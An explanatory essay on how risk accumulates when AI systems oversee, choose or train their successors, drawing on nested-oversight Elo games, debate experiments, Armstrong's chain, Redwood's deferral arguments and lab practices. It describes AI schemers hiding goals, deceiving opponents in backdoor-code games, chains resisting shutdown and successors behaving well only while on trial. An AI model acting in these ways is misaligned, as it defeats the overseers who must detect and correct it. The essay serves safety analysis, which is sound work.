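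If the guard has no advantage over an equally able opponent, it is the weaker player at every level, however small the steps. Extra levels then only add games that it will probably lose. Engels and colleagues prove that a single level is best in this case and whenever the game strongly favours the opponent.

There is also a simple result for games that strongly favour the guard. Each level then has a small risk of about 10^(−a/400) × 10^(G/(400n)), and the total is roughly n times that. The total is smallest when

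n = G × log(10)/400,

where log is the natural logarithm. This is one level for every 174 points of general rating, or about nine levels for a gap of 1,500. The guard's lead doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer who knows only that the lead is large can still choose the number of levels.

The guard's lead over an equally able opponent determines whether the total risk is low enough. To cross a 400-point gap with a total risk of 1%, the developer would need two levels and a lead of about 1,120 points. For a 1,500-point gap, the lead would have to be about 1,350 points.

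A wider gap in general ability can make oversight easier if the gap in skill at the game stays the same. Suppose the target is 200 points more skilled as an opponent than the first guard is as a guard. If the target is also 200 points more able in general, the developer does best with a single level, which succeeds 24% of the time. If it is 600 points more able, opponents close to the first guard's general ability must be much less skilled than the guard. The developer can work up from these opponents to the target in three levels and succeed 44% of the time.

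In the actual games, the slopes were not equal. For Mafia, debate and wargames, the best number of levels increased with the gap, because the guards' advantage grew as they got stronger and extra levels made use of it. For backdoor code, two levels were best over a limited range. Beyond that range, one level was best, because the opponents' faster improvement had cancelled the guards' lead.

### Extending the formula to an endless chain

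Engels and colleagues chose the number of levels for one target model. A successor chain has no final target, so the following extension of their formula is an illustration and not their claim. Suppose each successor is more able than the last by a fixed amount, and the guard at step n has a lead of A_n over the model it supervises. The step risk is then

p_n = 1 / (1 + 10^(A_n/400)).

If the lead stays at 200 points, each step has a 24% risk of failure, and only 6% of chains survive ten steps. If it instead starts at 200 points and grows by 100 points at each step, the odds of failure fall by about 44% each time. The risks then shrink almost geometrically, so their sum is finite, and 52% of chains survive forever.

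| Guard's lead | Survival after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points at every step | 6.4% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| 200 points, growing by 100 a step | 51.8% | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| The same, but never above 1,000 points | 51.7% | 38.9% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 945 points, growing by 100 a step | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Only the last chain meets the developer's 1% budget. It needs a guard that wins more than 99.5% of the time at the first step, because a lead that grows later cannot undo an early failure.

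The guard's lead grows only if guards gain more from general ability than opponents do. For example, if one point of general ability adds 1.5 points to a guard's skill and one point to an opponent's, and successors are 200 points apart, the lead grows by 100 points a step. If both gain equally, the lead stays constant. Smaller steps then increase the lead, but never beyond the guard's lead at equal ability, so the risk per step has a fixed minimum. If opponents gain more than guards, as in backdoor code, the lead shrinks until failure is likely at every step.

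The lead can grow quite slowly and still keep the total risk bounded. If the lead at step n is a fixed multiple of log₁₀(n), the step risks have a finite sum whenever the multiplier is above 400. At exactly 400, the risk at step n is 1/(n + 1), and the chain is certain to fail eventually. A lead that starts at 886 points and gains 800 every time the number of steps grows tenfold gives a risk of about 0.61%/n² at step n and a total within 1%.

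Levelling off is a more serious problem. If both guards and opponents reach the best possible play, the guards' lead stops growing and the step risk becomes constant. In the third row of the table this happens at 1,000 points, where each step has a 0.32% risk and the half-life is about 220 steps. If only the guards level off, the step risk rises. Under the three-stage model of Engels and colleagues, any chain whose guards eventually stop improving will therefore fail, unless the best possible guard never loses. For an open-ended task such as finding hidden flaws in a successor, nobody knows at what level guards or opponents would stop improving, or which would stop first.

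### How far to trust the estimates

Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025. Their models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap they could test was 274 points. They calculated the success rates at a 400-point gap by assuming that the straight lines continue and that no skill levels off.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by Canale (2026), gives a mathematical reason to be careful with such lines. It concerns the effort needed to keep each kind of risk below a target as models grow. If the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates how fast it grows for large ones. Suppose one risk takes 100√N units of effort for a model of size N, and another takes N^1.5. Increasing the size from 1 to 10 multiplies the total by 3.4, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies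 it by 29, because the second risk now accounts for most of the effort.

In a small test on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the training needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew roughly as N^0.48 over the whole range, where N is the number of parameters, but almost in proportion to N at the largest sizes. Canale studied effort, not Elo ratings, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the games. But an opponent's rating also averages over several ways of winning, and the way that improves fastest may have little effect on a weak model's rating.

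The opponents in the games were ordinary models instructed to deceive. Engels and colleagues say that training the models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this with many commercial models. The measured ratings could therefore underestimate an opponent trained this way.

Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of general ability, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. It records which answers people prefer in conversation. If a new model became much better at hiding faults in code but no more pleasant to talk to, its rating would hardly change, so a developer relying on that rating would use too few levels.

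Multiplying the success rates of the levels also ignores any dependence between them. If two levels each succeed 70% of the time, both succeed 49% of the time when they are independent, 70% when they fail on the same cases, and 40% when they never fail on the same case. Records from real use can't yet show how dependent the levels are, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

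### Newer tests of guards

No published study appears to have repeated all four games with 2026 models, but several newer experiments test the calculations' underlying assumption that a more capable model is a better guard.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran 14,000 games of a simplified Mafia with ten models. In each game, a detective who knew the culprit and the culprit itself both tried to persuade a villager, who then had to choose between them. The results fitted the formula

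log(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where p is the culprit's chance of winning, m its skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at conveying the truth, and v the villager's sensitivity to the difference. In the Elo formula, a given lead always has the same effect. Here, a villager with v near zero votes almost at random, however convincing the detective is.

Larger models were not consistently better. As the villager, the small model Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7% of the time, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 also ranked behind two models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters. This game differs from the one Engels and colleagues used, and small changes affected the results. For example, detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last. But if the next model in a chain can be a worse guard than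 the one before, the developer has to test each new guard on the oversight task.

Newer debate experiments are a similar reason for caution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic's arguments to those of the model that wrote the answer improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings, by 14 to 16 points in the main tests, and made no clear difference in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's general ability didn't predict which pairings would benefit, although five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

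In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy, 85.3%, but fell to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Panels of three to seven AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, so adding overseers at one level may not make up for a weak overseer.

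### Small steps in training

A developer can also use intermediate models to train a stronger one, though the evidence for taking small steps is mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that, on chess puzzles, training the largest model through two intermediate sizes worked substantially better than having the weakest model train it directly. But the paper concluded that this simple method would not be enough for models much smarter than their supervisors.

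*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found that adding an intermediate model also lowered a measure of how much the strongest model deceived its supervisor, possibly because the intermediate model knew about some cases the weakest one did not, which left the strongest model fewer opportunities to deceive. Nested oversight needs this benefit, but the strongest model in the experiment was Mistral-7B, which is small.

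Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found the opposite for mathematics. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter expert with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach larger models either directly or through a chain of intermediate sizes. The teacher scores each piece of text the student writes.

| Student's size | Best score with direct teaching | Best score through a chain |
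|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Every chain did worse than direct teaching, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones, though the differences were small. The intermediate teachers were better at mathematics than the original expert. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 53.0% to the expert's 39.8%, yet its student did slightly worse than the expert's student. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only some of what the original expert learned.

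These experiments measured how well a skill passed from model to model, and none included an opponent trying to defeat a guard. They still matter for choosing the number of levels, because the formula for nested oversight assumes that each intermediate model's greater ability makes it a better overseer. If a developer adds a level whose model supervises no better than the old one, the extra level only adds another chance to fail.

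## Letting AI systems choose and train their successors

In nested oversight, the developer still decides which models to use and when to move to a stronger one. A developer could instead leave those decisions to the AI systems, so that each one chooses, trains and approves the next, and people check only the first.

### Armstrong's chain

*Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008) summarised an early proposal of this kind. People check an AI they can understand, that AI checks a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to an AI far beyond human understanding. The lesser AIs stay in place, so a whole chain leading back to people checks the one at the top.

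The top AI would predict the consequences of a particular moral system, and people would decide whether they could accept them. Armstrong thought people were clueless at predicting these consequences but skilled at judging them. In the abstract of a talk, he said that his approach reduces the problem of making an AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trusting it. But the debate experiments suggest that people judge less well when a capable system chooses what to show them.

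*AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, dates the original paper to 2007 and lists the drawbacks Armstrong saw. Each AI can be only as advanced as its creator can understand, and the checks at every level slow the work. The chain would also learn only from present human values, so he thought it unlikely to produce anything close to the best possible future.

He also gave rules for failures. If any AI in the chain reports that it or another is untrustworthy, or if the chain passes its checks but behaves badly, people collect diagnostic information and start again from an AI they can understand. If the chain can prevent them from shutting it down, they can only negotiate. If it breaks without anyone noticing, humanity is probably doomed.

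Restarting is sensible after any single failure, but it raises the risk of the whole process. Suppose 90% of attempts fail visibly, 9% produce a safe chain and 1% produce a chain with an unnoticed break. If people restart after every visible failure until an attempt produces a chain that seems safe, that chain has a 10% chance of being broken. To keep this risk to 1% or less, safe chains would have to be at least 99 times as common as chains with an unnoticed break.

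### Three ways to hand over

A developer can lose effective oversight without deciding to give it up. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, they do as much work as 5,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Someone may still have to approve the results without being able to check them.

A developer who plans for this has three main options:

- **One handover.** An AI system takes over all the remaining work of building a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person.
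- **Repeated handovers.** The first system only has to build a more capable successor and check that it is safe. The successor then does the same.
- **An AI adviser.** The system investigates whether the developer should make one of these handovers, possibly to the adviser itself.

The number of handovers the developer makes can understate the total risk. A system that takes over all the remaining work will probably build several generations of successors, and each generation adds a step risk even though the developer handed over only once. An adviser helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the system it assesses. If an adviser with harmful goals recommends itself, it provides no protection.

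Before any handover, the first system should be at least as trustworthy as the people it replaces and at least as capable at everything the work requires.

The developer can test a system's capability much as an employer would, with interviews and supervised work. To test it on longer projects, the developer could remove the safety research of 2024 and 2025 from the training data and see whether the system reproduces the main results.

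Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because the system has to remain as safe during the work as it appeared in tests. There are four main arguments that it will:

- The system has acceptable goals and isn't hiding others, so it will try to keep itself and its successors safe.
- Even if some agents have harmful goals, other agents watch them closely enough to prevent harm. For example, four models could test one another so that all four would have to misbehave at about the same time to escape notice.
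- AI systems under human supervision have already done years' worth of research on whether to hand over, and more human research would be unlikely to change their answer.
- The agents have reasons to behave well, such as payment for reporting one another's misconduct.

The second argument is weak if the agents are copies of one model, because a shared flaw could make all four misbehave at once. The payments in the fourth argument work only on agents that want what the developer offers and believe the developer will keep the promise.

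### Comparing AI systems with the people they replace

These conditions compare the AI system with human staff, who also make mistakes and leak secrets, and who could sabotage the work. If the system is more capable and more trustworthy than the staff, replacing them with it reduces the risk.

Supporters extend this comparison to later generations by induction. They argue that the agents at first keep themselves safe at least as well as people would, and that if this holds at one stage, the agents will preserve it at the next. The argument requires the agents' failures to be no more correlated with one another than with human failures. Otherwise, a bad idea that a person might have noticed could spread through all the agents.

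Even if this argument is right, it doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose each successor carries a 0.1% risk of irreversible failure when people choose and train it, and the same risk when the AI system does. An endless chain would then be certain to fail in either case. If the AI system produced successors faster than people would, it would use up the developer's 1% risk budget sooner.

Human control has its own cumulative risk. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* argues that if people remained in charge without superintelligence for a few hundred more years, engineered pandemics, nuclear war or some other weapon would probably destroy humanity. A developer who accepts this might choose a handover that exceeds the 1% budget because they think continued human control is riskier. The developer should state that reason separately from any claim that the chain is safe.

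### Handing over trust before handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes two things a developer can hand over to AI systems, trust and decisions. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position where the systems could choose to do them serious harm. They hand over decisions when the systems determine what happens in practice, even if people formally approve it. The essay compares handing over decisions to the rule of a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would study the vizier.

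Handing over trust matters more for total risk than handing over decisions, because people may be unable to reverse a mistake afterward. A committee could still approve every successor long after losing the power to stop a harmful one. *Types of Handoff to AIs* predicts that most powerful actors will hand over trust too early and decisions too late.

One commenter objected that the line is hard to draw. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but nobody says its shareholders have handed over trust. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how many competing AI systems share the power. A developer can account for both points by estimating, at each step, the chance that people could still detect and undo a bad choice.

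### Deferring at the lowest sufficient capability

Redwood Research argues that a developer who plans to hand over to AI systems should use ones only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. Less capable systems are less likely to be schemers, meaning systems that pretend to share the developer's goals while working against them. They are also easier to oversee, and if they turn out to be schemers, people have a slightly better chance of recovering.

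Redwood Research argues that starting with a more capable system would save little time, because human preparation would take up most of the process anyway. For example, people might need 90 days to prepare the handover, after which the system has to do work that would take people a year. The whole process would take about 108 days if the system works at 20 times human speed and about 91 days at 500 times, a saving of only 17 days. The first system can also decide later whether to build a faster successor.

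Even the minimum capability needed for this work might be dangerous. Some of the work may require a system that learns from limited data as well as a top human expert does. Such a system could also train on far more data than any person could read, and might quickly become superhuman. Redwood Research tentatively thinks the work doesn't require this ability, but says this is unclear.

Redwood Research also gives a rough estimate, with a question mark, that after a good start, AI systems with about a month's lead over outside dangers would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks. That could still leave a risk of nearly 10%, about ten times the developer's risk budget. The essay also mostly assumes that someone has separately ensured that the first systems aren't schemers. Redwood Research says that a rushed handover "poses huge risks" and that it would much prefer more time.

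In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the Redwood essay's author added that handing over trust may be a good idea even if there is a serious chance the systems are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. The reply was that people shouldn't treat such a handover as reasonable just because it will probably happen.

### Objections to handing over

Critics ask how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI that can. If human judges always reward reassuring answers, training will produce a system that reassures them. Defenders reply that people can judge how a system changes its mind when it sees new evidence, even if they can't judge its final conclusions. They would train it to revise its views as a careful researcher does, then let it work for much longer than any person could.

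One version of this plan starts with an AI that imitates a particular researcher working for three months. Many copies of it build and check an imitation of the same researcher working for six months. Copies of the six-month version then build a twelve-month version, and so on. Reaching 32 years takes seven doublings, so a developer who accepts a total risk of 1% could allow about 0.14% per doubling. Critics doubt that even the first doubling would work. Some problems need a long series of thoughts that build on one another, and several people who each work for three months and leave notes can't always replace one person who works for six.

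Good behaviour in tests may also fail to carry over to new kinds of decision. A kind and honest musician could still do great damage running the economy. Similarly, an AI that sincerely follows its instructions could still choose a dangerous successor because it lacks judgement, and a test for schemers wouldn't detect this.

There is also dispute over what the developer should do when a test finds a schemer. Training the model until it passes may only teach it to hide its goals better. The developer could instead discard the model, change the training method and start again, using the test only to decide which models to keep. This puts less pressure on models to fool the test, but it works like Armstrong's restarts. If half of all new models are schemers and the test catches 90% of them, about 9% of the models that pass are still schemers.

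### Whether successors would correct inherited errors

Both plans for handing over depend on later systems repairing the faults of earlier ones. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which first systems that are aligned, wise and competent enough make their successors more so, and the chain moves towards good behaviour. Christiano earlier argued similarly that a corrigible system, which helps people correct it, would also help them make it and its successors more corrigible.

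Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not about how it works or how hard it is to reach. It also says the extra research needed to stay inside might take almost no effort, or ten times as much as making the systems more capable. In the second case, a company that did all of that research could fall far behind its competitors.

A simple model shows what self-correction can achieve. Let d_n measure how far generation n's goals are from the intended ones, with zero meaning no deviation. Each generation removes half of the deviation it inherits and adds a new error e_n:

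d_n = d_(n−1)/2 + e_n.

Suppose the size of the new error never exceeds 1. If the deviation starts at no more than 2, the half that carries over is at most 1, so the next deviation is also at most 2, and the same holds for every later generation. Even if every new error adds 1, a deviation that starts at 10 falls to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and keeps approaching 2. If any deviation up to 2 is harmless, a chain that starts within that range can continue forever without failing.

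This is the best case for self-correction, because the step risks are exactly zero even though the new errors never shrink. It requires a strict upper limit on those errors and a safe range wide enough for the rate of correction. If each generation removed only a tenth of the deviation it inherited, the deviation could reach 10.

If new errors have no upper limit and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every generation, the deviation's standard deviation settles at about 1.15. Most generations stay close to zero, but even a model with no deviation has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of producing a successor more than 5 from zero. The chance never falls below that in any generation, so the chain eventually leaves this range, or any other fixed range, with probability 1. The table starts each chain at zero.

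| Largest safe deviation | Risk per generation once settled | Generations within a 1% budget | Half-life in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 1,900 | 20 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 68,000 | 680 | 47,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 4.9 million | 49,000 | 3.4 million |

A slightly wider safe range makes the chain last much longer, but only if very large errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies. If one generation in 10,000 instead adds an error of 20, perhaps because someone tampered with the training data, these large errors alone would use up the developer's budget in 100 generations, even with the widest of the three ranges. Correcting earlier errors can't prevent this. Evidence that successors usually repair small faults is therefore little help in estimating the total risk, which may come almost entirely from rare large faults.

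The model also assumes that each AI knows which direction to correct in. If the first system's understanding of the intended goal is off by 3 units and its successors inherit the error, they will converge on a deviation of 3 while their own checks show steady improvement. Correction may also stop once the deviation is large enough, because a system with very different goals has no reason to restore the original ones.

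### Limits a developer can set

Four practical measures can reduce the total risk, but they work in different ways.

| Measure | Effect on step risk | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the number of handovers | None, or an increase if each step is larger | Shorter |
| Keep an older trusted version | Lower, if people can restore it in time | None |
| Wait between handovers | Lower, if faults appear while people can still reverse them | Fewer successors a year |
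| Stop when the evidence falls short | Lower, if the test catches flawed successors | Shorter |

The simplest way to bound the total risk is to cap the number of handovers. If each handover carries a 0.1% risk, ten of them stay just within a 1% budget. But if the developer reaches the same final capability in five larger steps with a 0.3% risk each, the total is about 1.5%. The successors also have to follow the cap, and a system that already makes the decisions might ignore it.

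A failure counts only if nobody can reverse it, so keeping an older version helps until a successor is able to block its own replacement. The older version can also review each new proposal against the same standard, which makes gradual drift easier to notice. But it becomes a weaker reviewer with every generation, because the gap in ability between it and the newest proposal widens.

Waiting and restoring work best together. Suppose one successor in 1,000 has a flaw that would eventually cause an irreversible loss. The developer limits each new successor's powers for 20 weeks, and monitoring has a 10% chance each week of exposing the flaw. About 12% of flaws would survive the wait unnoticed. If people can restore the old version in nine out of ten cases where monitoring exposes the flaw, the step risk falls from 0.1% to 0.021%. The budget then lasts for about 48 handovers instead of ten,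 but those would take about 18 years. If a successor can tell that it is on trial and behaves well until the trial ends, waiting achieves almost nothing.

Being able to stop the chain helps a developer stay within a lifetime error budget. If the developer allows a risk of 1%/[k(k + 1)] at step k, the first three steps use at most 0.75%, and the fourth successor must have a risk of no more than 0.05%. If the developer can't show this, it ends the chain, and the total risk stays within the budget. Keeping to this rule is hard after three apparent successes, especially if a competitor is about to take its own fourth step.

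### What the companies do now

OpenAI's most recent proposal would make such stops an industry-wide rule, so a developer that stopped would lose less ground to competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published in December, the company wants limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. The first check would measure how well people can monitor the model, but the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what would count as passing.

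OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described safety reviews at three stages of a model's life: research in closed environments, use by employees and release to customers. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. These stages give people time to find faults while a model's powers are limited. But they cover a single model, and a chain of successors also needs a limit on the risk from one model to the next.

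OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

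A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. A member of another team looks for gaps in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new problem could invalidate the case, the company must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run. These rules let several people stop a chain, but they don't help if the safety case and the dissenting report miss the same flaw.

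OpenAI has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to continue without asking permission. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base model. This amounts to returning to an earlier version if the faults came from the final training, but later models could inherit the faults if they came from the base model.

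AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors at Anthropic. The company said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

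About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and a monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. It blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. The blocked share can't serve as a step risk because it leaves out the actions the monitor missed.

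Anthropic's agents also do safety research, such as their work on weak supervision. In a sample week in July, around 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. Raj reports that the company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. The 6% figure therefore can't show whether Anthropic does enough safety work to stay inside the basin that Redwood Research describes.

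The clearest example of waiting for evidence comes from August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Staff are also expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule could stop a slow attack, but an agent might do something irreversible before the 30 minutes are up.

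None of these accounts appears to include a figure for cumulative risk across generations, or a risk budget that successive models share. OpenAI requires a separate safety case for each training run, and Anthropic measures how much of the work Claude does and how often monitors intervene. If every safety case correctly showed a risk of no more than 0.1% and a company started a new run every month, the runs could together use up a 1% budget in ten months, even though each case looked reassuring.
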